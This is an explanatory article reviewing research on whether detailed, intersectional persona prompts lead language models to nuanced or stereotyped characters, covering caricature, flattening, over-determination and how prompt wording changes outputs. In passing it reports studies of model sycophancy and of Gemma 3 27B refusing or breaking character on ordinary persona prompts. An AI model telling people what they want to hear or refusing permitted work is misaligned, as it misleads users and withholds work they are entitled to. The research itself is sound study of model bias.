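# Intersectional persona prompting: do detailed identities give language models nuanced or stereotyped characters?

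## Persona prompts, combined identities and what counts as a stereotype

A persona prompt tells a large language model to answer as a described person. Attributes are the stated facts about that person, such as age, nationality or occupation, and a prompt can include one or dozens of them. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) sets out a typical series of increasingly detailed prompts. It starts with a single sentence naming an occupation, then adds a name, age, race, gender and location, then education, income, religion and politics (about 60 words in all), and ends with a life story of roughly 150 words.

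Researchers disagree about how adding detail to a persona affects the simulation. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personalities closer to human norms. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer profiles made personas harder to tell apart and often made the simulation less faithful. Some of the conflict comes from the word "stereotyped", which covers several different failures, and a profile can avoid one of them and still produce another.

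### Where detailed personas appear

Role-play is the most familiar use of persona prompts. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey, lists chatbot characters, video games and digital clones of real people as applications. A persona may be a demographic type (an ancient Greek philosopher), a known character (Socrates) or a profile built up from one user's data.

Synthetic respondents are persona-prompted models that answer a survey in place of people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 of them from real participants in the European Social Survey, with 31 attributes each. Their sample prompt describes a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who has 14 years of education and a paid job, lives in a household of three and is coping on her present income. It then gives her ratings of 21 personal values, such as following traditions or caring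 for nature, on a scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The survey question follows, in this case how worried she is about climate change.

Simulated users stand in for customers when developers test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as rebooking a flight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. Other simulated users supply training conversations, and *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) generated a bank of more than 740,000 profiles for this purpose. Profiles can be stereotyped before any model plays the character. The early profiles for Switzerland repeatedly had watchmakers and software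 engineers, so the researchers began to draw occupations independently of region.

A profile may also describe the user, as in "the user is a 62-year-old engineer" instead of "you are a 62-year-old engineer." Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, call this personalization and distinguish it from role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model. The two uses carry different risks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, varies a profile of the user to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The same profile can serve both purposes. In the pipeline of Doan and colleagues, one model rewrites a user's messages in the voice of a profile, and the model that replies receives that profile as a description of its user. The evidence in the following sections concerns personas that the model itself takes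 on, unless the text says otherwise.

### Intersectionality, and the narrower question of addition

An intersectional profile combines two or more social identities, such as Black and Republican. The term goes back to legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which criticised American discrimination law for treating race and sex as separate categories. It discusses *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a federal case decided in 1976. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. Five of them sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women for years, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommending that it be joined to another race case against the company, and refused to let the plaintiffs combine the two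 grounds.

Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She called the intersectional experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". This is a claim about how institutions treat people and how those people experience that treatment.

Survey researchers ask a narrower question: whether the opinion differences associated with each attribute can be added to predict the opinions of people who have both. Suppose 50% of all adults agree with a statement, along with 55% of women and 60% of people over sixty. Women are 5 points above the average and people over sixty are 10 points above it, so addition predicts that 65% of women over sixty agree. If a survey finds 80% instead, the combination is associated with 15 points of agreement that the separate differences don't account for.

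Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found that real subgroups' answers to US surveys were close to the sum of the effects of their separate attributes. They treat this as a separate question from Crenshaw's account, which their test neither captures nor contradicts. A layoff can affect only Black women even if Black women's opinions on climate policy reflect the separate effects of race and gender added together. A model still needs to account for every attribute when the effects are additive, because each one contributes to the sum.

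### Four failures and one engineer

The example that follows is invented. A model receives the profile of a 62-year-old Nigerian woman who is a structural engineer, and a question about how she sees retirement. A nuanced reply might be:

> "I've told the firm I'll stop at 65, though I may give up the site visits before then. Inflation has eaten a good part of my savings, so we'll see. I'm more worried about the empty week. My husband retired at 60 and has been reorganising the kitchen ever since."

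The text includes her age and work, but also details that no one could have inferred from the profile. Another woman with the same four attributes might be longing to stop working, or might have stopped already.

Caricature exaggerates the features that set a group apart. As a caricature, the engineer would say, "As a proud Nigerian woman who broke barriers in a man's world, I will retire the way I build bridges, on strong foundations, with the whole village around me and jollof on the fire." This reply mentions every attribute in her persona but nothing specific about her retirement. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, set two conditions for a caricature and developed text measures for both. The reply must be recognisably different from a default person's reply (individuation), and it must exaggerate what is typical of the persona at the expense of the topic. Meeting only the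 first condition is harmless, because groups do differ on some subjects. In one of their examples, GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, turned to identity issues when it wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but kept to electronics when it wrote as a default "person". They also distinguish a stereotype, which is a generalisation about a social category, from a caricature, which is a particular portrayal that may or may not contain a stereotype.

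Flattening makes the members of one group more alike than real members are. A model playing a woman might give a sensible reply, such as "I'll keep consulting part-time for a few years. I enjoy the work and my savings need the time." The problem appears only if the model plays a hundred such women and ninety of them say the same. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people and found less variety in the models' answers on nearly every measure. Asked about life as a nonbinary person, the models often mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant described using both "he" and "they". The study treats misportrayal and essentializing as separate but related problems. In misportrayal, answers resemble what outsiders imagine a group would say, and essentializing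 treats an identity as a fixed set of traits.

In attribute collapse, the model answers from one or two stated attributes and ignores the rest. An example is the reply "At 62 I'm counting the days. I want to slow down, look after my health and see more of the grandchildren." A Norwegian bus driver of the same age could have given the same reply. It is not exaggerated, and a reader checking only for offensive clichés would accept it.

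Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" when a profile predicts the model's answers far better than it predicts the answers of real people who fit it. Suppose the engineer rates her wish to retire at three out of ten, which is a possible answer. But the rating is always six if she is an accountant instead, and always four if she is a man, while real accountants and engineers give ratings across the whole scale. Here too, a single reply can't show the problem. Measuring it requires calculating how closely answers follow profiles across many of both.

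### Variance explained

Variance explained is the share of the differences between answers that stated attributes predict. It runs from 0, where the attributes don't help predict the answer, to 1, where they predict it exactly. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much eight people look forward to retirement, followed by the ratings from three imaginary models playing the same people.

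| | Four engineers | Four nurses | Share explained by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 17% |
| Model A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 67% |
| Model B | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 44% |
| Model C | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0% |

The real people's ratings average 6, and the squared distances of the eight ratings from 6 add up to 48. Replacing each rating with the average for that person's occupation, which is 5 for engineers and 7 for nurses, puts everyone one point from 6, so the squares add up to 8. Occupation therefore explains 8/48, or 17%, of the variation in the ratings.

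Model A gets both averages exactly right, so checking only the averages would not reveal a problem. But it shows less variation within each occupation than humans do, which makes it both flattened and over-determined. Model B keeps the human spread within each occupation but doubles the gap between occupations, so it is over-determined without being flattened. Model C is also flattened, but occupation has no effect in it.

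Real models produce gaps this large. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, the 31 attributes explain 19% of the variation among people, against 70% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These percentages can be high just because a model's answers vary so little, as in Model A. Suchecki and Florès therefore also measured the predictable variation as a fraction of the human variation. The models still scored higher, at 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, against 0.192 for people.

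Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Chen and colleagues call over-determination "stereotyping", describe the resulting population as a "caricature", and present both as the opposite of flattening. They use "flattening" for the loss of differences between groups, while Wang and colleagues use it for the loss of differences within a group. In Wang and colleagues' sense, stereotyping and flattening are not opposites, as Model A shows.

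### Why one cure can feed another failure

Stressing an attribute that the model has ignored is a way to counter attribute collapse, but it risks stereotyping. If the engineer answers as any 62-year-old would, a prompt that stresses that she is Nigerian may well lead the model to mention jollof. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, whose models tended to drop race and religion, warn that emphasizing race more without measured group differences as a target brings caricature back. An instruction to avoid stereotypes has the opposite risk, because it can make the model ignore the profile altogether.

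Models that follow a profile more closely can also exaggerate it. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with 26 attributes, including high or low levels of personality traits. The models that followed the assigned levels most faithfully separated "high" and "low" characters by more than six standard deviations. Personality researchers consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. More detail may not help either. Suchecki and Florès caution that it can make answers more predictable without recovering the person behind them.

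Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not fix flattening when Wang and colleagues tried it with GPT-4. By the time the model's wording was as varied as people's, its text had become incoherent and was still less varied than theirs by every measure of meaning.

### What a fair test needs

A test for stereotyping needs real people with the same profile for comparison, because real groups usually differ to some degree. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models they tested. A model in which politics made no difference would also be wrong. The comparison has to use the same attributes and the same calculation for the people and the model. Chen and colleagues also use a baseline, a lookup table of how people with given demographics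 usually answer. A simulation that does no better than this table has added nothing about the individual.

The second requirement is an allowance for sampling noise, which matters more for intersectional profiles because fewer respondents fit them. A single wave of a major US survey panel contains about thirty Black Republicans. If 20 people are sampled from a population where half agree with a statement, 8 or 12 of them could easily agree by chance, and even a perfect simulation would then appear to be off by ten percentage points. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this noise by randomly splitting each real subgroup in half and comparing the halves. On average, about 8% of respondents would have to change their answers for the halves to match when one attribute defined the group, 12% with two and 15% with three.

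Ignoring noise in the human data can create a false finding. The raw results suggested that models do worst on unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, for whom the simulation's error was 0.277 on the same scale. Noise from the small human sample accounted for 0.099 of that. The remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for a typical profile, and across all profiles the apparent penalty for unusual combinations disappeared once noise was taken into account.

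## How models describe themselves when given a combined identity

Researchers can study how a model portrays a combined identity simply by asking it to describe itself as a person with that identity. Free text doesn't limit the model to preset options, so it can reveal associations that a multiple-choice answer would hide. However, self-descriptions are harder to score than survey answers, and the scoring methods differ in which failures they can detect.

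### Finding the words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for portraits of people of a given ethnicity and gender. They paired five ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle-Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person), for 15 combinations. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They used six wordings of the prompt and collected 15 replies to each, which gave 90 portraits per combination from each model, or 2,700 in all. The GPT-3.5 portraits date from December 2022 and the GPT-4 portraits from May 2023, so the findings describe older models, but later studies have borrowed much of the method.

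In one sample, GPT-4, writing as an Asian woman, describes a petite frame that is "both elegant and unassuming" and irises that "seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry". Writing as a White man, it describes pale skin that reddens if he is careless with sunscreen.

To measure such contrasts, the researchers borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics, where a marked form carries something extra and an unmarked form is the default. English plurals, for example, add an "-s" to the singular. Social categories can work similarly, since American texts often mention a person's race only if the person isn't White. The researchers therefore treated "White" and "man" as the defaults and looked for words that distinguished other groups from them.

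For each word, they compared the odds of its appearing in two sets of portraits, took the logarithm of the ratio and divided it by its standard error. This gives a z-score, and they kept words that scored above 1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance. Suppose a word appears 4 times in 10,000 words about Black women and once in 10,000 words about White people. The ratio is four to one, but the z-score is only about 1.2, so the word drops out. With 40 appearances against 10, the ratio hardly changes and the z-score rises to about 3.9. (These numbers are invented, and the real calculation also adds background counts from the other portraits, which keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios.)

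A word counts as distinctive of a combined identity only if it passes this test twice. For Black women, it must distinguish their portraits from White people's and also from men's. In GPT-4's portraits, the distinctive words included "strength", "resilience" and "crown" for Black women, "petite", "delicate" and "silky" for Asian women, "hijab" and "modest" for Middle-Eastern women, and "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm" for Latina women. White people's distinctive words were mostly plain descriptions of colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles". The words for nonbinary people, "identity", "norms" and "expectations", were about being nonbinary.

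The portraits of each group remained distinguishable even after the researchers removed pronouns and explicit mentions of race and gender. A classifier trained on the edited text identified which group a portrait described with 96% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

They also asked for stories, with similar results. In one sample story, a White man called Jack saves up and travels the world. Li Hua, an Asian woman, has to prove herself in a White, male-dominated technology firm, and Delilah Washington, a Black woman, wins a promotion despite her colleagues' prejudice. Either woman's story would be reasonable on its own, but across the whole set, words such as "determined" and "dreams" clustered in stories about marked groups, especially women of colour.

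Cheng and colleagues compared the models' portraits with ones that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had collected in 2022 from Black and White Americans, who described themselves and also wrote as an imagined Black or White person. They counted the words in each portrait that appeared on existing lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The models' portraits contained a higher share of listed words than the human ones did. GPT-4 used words from each list more often when portraying the group that list describes.

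GPT-3.5's White portraits contained more words from the Black list than its Black portraits did. The list includes "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used both for White men. Counting words from a fixed list doesn't show whether a word is a stereotype in a particular sentence, which is one reason the researchers preferred to identify distinctive words from the texts themselves. But only the fixed lists had a human baseline, which covers only Black and White people. For groups such as Latina women or Middle-Eastern nonbinary people, the study compares the model's portraits only with its other portraits.

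### Which tropes belong to the combination?

Cheng and colleagues argue that combined identities have stereotypes of their own, such as the strong, resilient Black woman. Their word lists support this only in part. Nearly every word that distinguishes GPT-4's descriptions of women of a particular ethnicity also appears on the list for that ethnic group or for women in general. For example, "petite" is on the list for Asian people, and "resilience" is on the list for Black people.

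The general lists pool all the combinations, so the overlap doesn't prove that these tropes come from a single attribute. GPT-4's list for women includes "latina", "hijab" and "abaya", which come from portraits of women in particular ethnic groups. The same list includes "curvaceous", which isn't on the list for Latine people. That word could be there only because GPT-4 often used it for Latina women, even if it never used it for other women.

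The double test can also make a word look intersectional when it isn't. The pool of men's portraits covers all five ethnic groups, so a word that GPT-4 used equally for Black men and Black women can still distinguish Black women from men in general. "African" and "ebony" both pass the test, though neither has much to do with gender. A more direct test would compare the gap in a word's use between Black women and Black men with the gap between White women and White men, to see if the first is larger. This would again test whether the effects of race and gender simply add up.

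Counting a trope separately for each combination of identities gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues did this for the words "resilient" and "resilience" and found them mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour.

### Why a recognisable voice is not yet a caricature

A request for a self-description invites the model to talk about identity. *CoMPosT* measures whether the model also does so when given another topic, which is more telling. Its experiments used GPT-4 to write online forum comments and interview answers. They covered 14 personas with one attribute each, such as Black, nonbinary, conservative or 80 years old, plus an unspecified "person" for comparison. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each pairing of persona and topic.

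The individuation score measures how easily a computer can tell the persona's texts from the default person's texts on the same topic. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A classifier is then trained on 80% of the texts to tell the two sets apart and tested on the remaining 20%. The score is the classifier's accuracy on that 20%, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

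Every persona scored above 0.95 in the interviews. The classifier picks up real disagreements between groups as well as caricature, so a high score alone doesn't show caricature. The score also rises when the texts within each set are very similar, as they were in the interviews, so flattening can contribute to a high score.

The exaggeration score asks whether the persona has crowded out the topic. It needs two more sets of texts, one that GPT-4 writes as the persona with no topic, and one that it writes about the topic with no persona. The researchers found the words that distinguish these sets, using the same kind of z-score as *Marked Personas*, and averaged the embeddings of the sentences containing them. This gives one point for the persona and one for the topic, and the direction from the topic to the persona serves as an axis. They measured how closely each text aligns with that axis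 and rescaled the result:

exaggeration = (persona on topic − topic alone) ÷ (persona alone − topic alone)

Suppose the alignment is 0.1 for GPT-4's comments about computers, 0.6 for its comments as a nonbinary person with no topic, and 0.5 for its comments about computers as a nonbinary person. The exaggeration score is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1), or 0.8. The nonbinary persona's comments about computers are much closer to general remarks by a nonbinary person than to remarks about computers.

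On the forum, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. Broad topics such as health or relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones, because they leave the model with little to write about except the persona. When the researchers narrowed the topic of health in five steps, the score fell.

The score compares GPT-4's texts only with other GPT-4 texts, so it doesn't show how often real nonbinary people mention their identity when they discuss computers. It can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona had low exaggeration scores even though its texts contained various gender stereotypes. For example, writing as a woman with no topic, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. Because each persona had only one attribute, the experiments can't show whether a second would have reduced or increased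 the exaggeration.

### Do models sound like members or like outsiders?

Wang and colleagues collected human answers, which *CoMPosT* lacks. The answers covered 16 identities, including four combinations of race and gender (Black women, Black men, White women and White men) and single categories of race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 people with that identity answered as themselves, and 100 people without it answered as they imagined someone with it would. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, whose makers had removed moralizing replies from the training examples.

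To test for misportrayal, the researchers used six measures of whether a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations or to the members' own words. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question. When the models were asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Two political questions per identity gave 48 comparisons. The answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of these for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people.

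Speaking as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" in a reply about immigration. This is an example of outsider-like text, because a sighted writer might well bring up blindness in this way.

The researchers suggest that the cause is training text that rarely records who wrote it. A passage that mentions "the Asian person" is often written about Asian people rather than by an Asian person. This would explain the result for White people, who seldom remark on their own race, but the study doesn't test the explanation directly. In many cases, members of a group and outsiders gave similar answers, though the differences were clearer for some identities, such as Black women. Where the two human groups barely differ, it matters less which one the model resembles. In tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, identity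 made little difference and the researchers found no misportrayal.

The models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the outsiders' imitations did. Flattening was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers sorted 100 replies to a question into five categories, the replies typically fell into only three. Model A in the earlier table of invented ratings shows the same pattern of wide gaps between groups and little variety within them.

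Another experiment compared demographic labels with other ways of getting varied answers. Some prompts described a persona through a short list of everyday facts, such as having a cat named George and liking chicken and rice. On three of the four models, these personas produced the widest range of replies, wider than labels for race, gender or age. Part of the gain on one measure came from the models repeating the facts in their answers.

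### Does a fuller profile push race into the background?

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) documents many of the same themes in newer open models, including resilience for Black personas and heritage for non-White ones. These themes appear less often when the prompt uses a name or an interview format.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, tested whether more attributes help. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about their traits, values, skills, aspirations and average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while posing as each participant, at four levels of detail. The first prompt gave only the person's race. The second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

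The racial vocabulary persisted even with the full profile. Across the four levels, the words that distinguished Hispanic personas from White ones included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz". Asian personas had "immigrant" and "kimchi", Black personas "resilience" and "jazz", and White personas "hiking" and "town". The participants wrote more about friends, work, home and things they liked. A 40-year-old Hispanic accountant could also write about her job or her age, so the emphasis on race looks like caricature and, to a degree, attribute collapse.

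Adding attributes did make the portraits more like the human ones. The table gives the averages for the three models together.

| | Race only | Race and age | Race, age and gender | All six attributes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within groups | 1.621 | 1.648 | 1.691 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
| Separation between groups | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.337 | 0.314 | 0.105 |
| Change from sentence to sentence | 1.165 | 1.237 | 1.242 | 1.267 | 1.276 |

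Variety is the average distance in meaning between texts from the same racial group. Separation compares this distance with the distance across the whole collection, and a high value suggests that the groups tell very different stories. Sentence-to-sentence change, in the last row, is how far each sentence moves in meaning from the one before. Increasing the number of attributes from one to six closed about a third of the gap with people in variety, 40% of the gap in separation, and almost all of the gap in sentence-to-sentence change.

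Some of the improvement may be superficial. Two personas with different jobs will write about different jobs, which raises the variety score whether or not either character is believable. The race-only prompts also repeated the same description for everyone in a racial group, so their portraits were bound to be similar. But repetition can't explain the differences between groups. With only race in the prompt, White personas scored 1.684 for variety and Asian personas 1.110, while the White and Asian participants scored nearly the same, at 1.917 and 1.857.

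The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts told the models their race but the questions to participants didn't mention it. Someone who has just read "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" has more reason to bring up race than someone asked to describe an average day. This cue may explain some of the emphasis on race, but it can't explain why the portraits of White personas, whose prompts also stated their race, used far fewer racial and cultural markers.

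Stereotypes can also appear in the details models invent about a character, such as their job, where a search for words like "resilient" or "exotic" would miss them. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit that includes OpenAI's GPT-5 series, looked at the jobs models gave to imagined people. Nearly all the models linked gay, lesbian and bisexual people with creative work. The GPT-5 models also associated non-heterosexual people with IT, while Mistral's models often gave lesbian characters jobs in healthcare.

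### Does a persona make descriptions less general?

People tend to describe behaviour they expect in abstract terms and behaviour that surprises them in concrete ones. Someone who thinks Germans are punctual might say that a German colleague who arrives on time "is reliable", but that one who arrives late "missed the 8:15 train". The first description turns one event into a trait, and psychologists treat such abstraction as a sign of stereotyping.

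Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, used this idea to test six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 710 pairs, each a social category and an attribute, from Reddit comments in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. The models then wrote short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who isn't, and a German with a random trait such as hating mice. Each model wrote as a generic AI assistant and as 11 personas, each defined by a political outlook or a generation, and the personas described other people rather than themselves.

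One measure was concreteness, which averages human ratings of individual words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). The Reddit comments averaged 3.35. When writing as an assistant, the Llama models averaged 3.06 and the Qwen models 2.92. The persona made little difference, as did whether the trait was stereotypical. On stereotypical pairs, the largest Llama model scored 3.00 as an assistant and with the generational personas, and 2.84 with the political ones. Belonging to the group being described also made little difference. When the same model described millennials, it scored 3.02 as a millennial and 3.03 as a baby boomer.

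The personas changed the wording. In a manual check of 720 replies from the two largest models, texts about stereotypical pairs averaged 2.7 out of 5 for similarity to the assistant's version, where 5 means the same content. A persona can therefore change what a text mentions without making it less general.

Sommerauer and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that all the descriptions were stereotyped. The theory predicts more abstract language for expected traits than for unexpected ones, but the models showed no consistent difference of this kind. They may just write generic prose about everyone. The Reddit comments may also be more concrete partly because they are people's remarks about themselves. Since every persona had only one attribute, the study doesn't show whether a combined identity would produce a more specific voice.

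### Flattering words and the limits of counting

Most of the distinctive words in these studies are compliments. The portraits in *Marked Personas* averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a standard sentiment program's scale from −1 to 1. People in the human baseline used a wider range of stereotype words, including negative ones. Words such as "lazy", "criminal" and "uneducated" never appeared in the models' portraits. The later models' descriptions were also flattering. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report an average sentiment of 0.81 for Hispanic personas, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

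Positive descriptions can also be stereotypes. Praising Black women for their resilience treats hardship as normal for them, and Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. Attempts to contradict a stereotype can have a similar effect. The word "independent" distinguished GPT-3.5's descriptions of women, and "leader" distinguished its descriptions of Black people. Singling out these qualities in groups stereotyped as lacking them suggests that the qualities are noteworthy in those groups.

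OpenAI hadn't published enough about its methods for the researchers to trace the cause. They point out that OpenAI had earlier instructed human raters to look for content that "denigrates a protected class", which wouldn't catch a flattering cliché. Refusals weren't a reliable safeguard either. ChatGPT declined to write portraits in 67 to 100% of attempts with four of the six prompts, but never with the other two, and the portraits it wrote showed similar patterns.

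Counting words across thousands of texts can reveal patterns that no single text would show, but it doesn't account for context. For example, "strong" is a distinctive word for Black personas, but one of GPT-3.5's White male personas has "a strong work ethic", and a simple count treats the two uses alike. Comparing personas with a default group also misses any cliché that the default group shares.

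Not every distinctive word is a stereotype. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the words that set the Asian participants apart from the White ones included "math", "anime" and "games". An auditor who didn't know that people had written these words might well blame a model for them. Judging whether a word does harm requires evidence from the people who read it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, surveyed people about gender errors in image search and found that some errors didn't reflect stereotypes and that some were more harmful than others.

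## How the wording and language of a profile change the character

*Marked Personas* and *A Tale of Two Identities* stated each identity directly in the prompt. A prompt can also signal an identity through a name, a form-like list or an earlier answer in an interview, and how the prompt conveys the identity can change the character as much as the identity itself does.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues reviewed 47 earlier papers and found that the prompts in them varied in two main ways. The first is how the prompt assigns the role. A direct prompt tells the model who it is, a third-person prompt asks it to think of someone and answer for them, and an interview prompt includes earlier answers in which the person stated their identity. The second is whether the prompt signals the identity with an ordinary label, with named fields or with a title and surname. The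 table shows the nine combinations for a Hispanic woman.

| | Label | Structured fields | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia" |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" | "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia" |
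| Interview | She has already said that she is a woman and Hispanic | She has already given her gender as "female" and her race/ethnicity as "Hispanic" | She has already given her name as Ms. Garcia |

Of the papers reviewed, 30 used direct prompts and 26 used labels. Only four used interviews, and only four used names.

### What reduced the clichés

Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They covered the same 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender as *Marked Personas*, with "Hispanic" in place of "Latine". The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, with 100 replies for each combination of prompt and group. The researchers also worded every prompt in two ways, to separate the effect of a format from that of a particular phrase.

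The researchers counted each group's distinctive words using the method from *Marked Personas*, then estimated how much each feature of the prompt changed the count when the other features stayed the same.

| Change in the prompt | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name instead of label | −4.5 | −6.2 | −18.9 | −5.6 | −14.2 |
| Fields instead of label | −2.9 | −2.1 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −6.3 |
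| Interview instead of direct | −3.5 | −6.1 | −15.3 | −3.7 | −11.6 |
| Second wording instead of first | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Hispanic instead of White persona | +1.1 | +3.0 | +14.2 | +6.9 | +6.3 |

These estimates imply that when a direct prompt asks Llama 3.3 70B to portray a Hispanic man, his self-descriptions contain about 32 distinctive words if the prompt introduces him with a label, but about 18 if it gives his name instead. Third-person prompts made little difference.

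Hispanic personas had significantly more distinctive words than White ones in every model except OLMo 2 7B, and Middle Eastern personas did in three of the five. Nonbinary personas' texts were less varied in meaning than men's in four models, but they had clearly more distinctive words in only one. Names increased variety within groups in all five models, and the interview format did so in three.

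The interview format made some models break character. Gemma 3 27B refused or answered as an AI system in up to 100% of attempts for some combinations of format and identity, especially nonbinary personas in interviews. The researchers removed these replies before scoring, so Gemma's good results for interviews cover only the replies that stayed in character.

### Hispanic personas that switch to Spanish

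All the prompts were in English, but some Hispanic personas replied in Spanish or mixed the two languages. One bio begins "Dominicana | Coffee, libros, y buena vibra". Overall, 10.5% of Hispanic personas' replies were non-English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

The rate of non-English replies varied widely between formats. When a third-person prompt used the label "Hispanic", 98.8% of OLMo 2 32B's self-descriptions and 69.5% of Gemma's were not in English. When the prompt used a Hispanic surname instead, both rates fell to zero. In the interview format, four of the models replied only in English even with the label, but Llama 3.1 8B still switched languages in 12.6% of its replies.

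Lutz and colleagues interpret the switch as a form of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats minority members as outsiders in their own country. Some bilingual Americans do mix languages in their bios, and the study has no human bios for comparison. But the rate of switching goes from almost 99% to zero depending on the prompt's wording, so it can't be a stable estimate of how Hispanic people write.

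### Survey answers and the size of the model

The same formats had smaller effects on survey answers. The models answered 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel as members of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women). The researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer option with the share of real group members who chose it. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match. Zero is a perfect match, and random answers scored 0.25.

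The interview format improved the match in four of the five models, but by at most 0.019. Names significantly improved it in one model and worsened it in another. The ranking of groups also changed. The models matched Black respondents best and White respondents worst, although White personas had some of the least stereotyped self-descriptions.

The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, did best on the surveys, with an average distance of 0.13, and was also among the least stereotyped in free text. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worst in free text and were no better than random answers on the surveys. Overconfidence partly explains the survey result. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases, while real groups are rarely so united. It was good at identifying the most popular answer, so its answers reflected something about each group's opinion but not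 the disagreement within the group.

Five models from three families are too few to isolate the effect of size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama used far more distinctive words than the 8-billion one, but the two OLMo models differed much less. The results do show that a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

### Why names may help, and where they mislead

Lutz and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Hispanic woman" is closely tied to generalisations about the group in the training text, whereas a name signals the group less directly. They note that Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from first names. On this account, a model playing Ms. Garcia can talk about her work or her weekend because the prompt doesn't make ethnicity the subject.

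However, a name can reduce stereotyping simply because the model doesn't connect it with the group. The free-text scores can't distinguish these explanations. They are based on the researchers' view that race and gender alone shouldn't change how personas describe themselves, so a model that ignored the persona's race would score very well.

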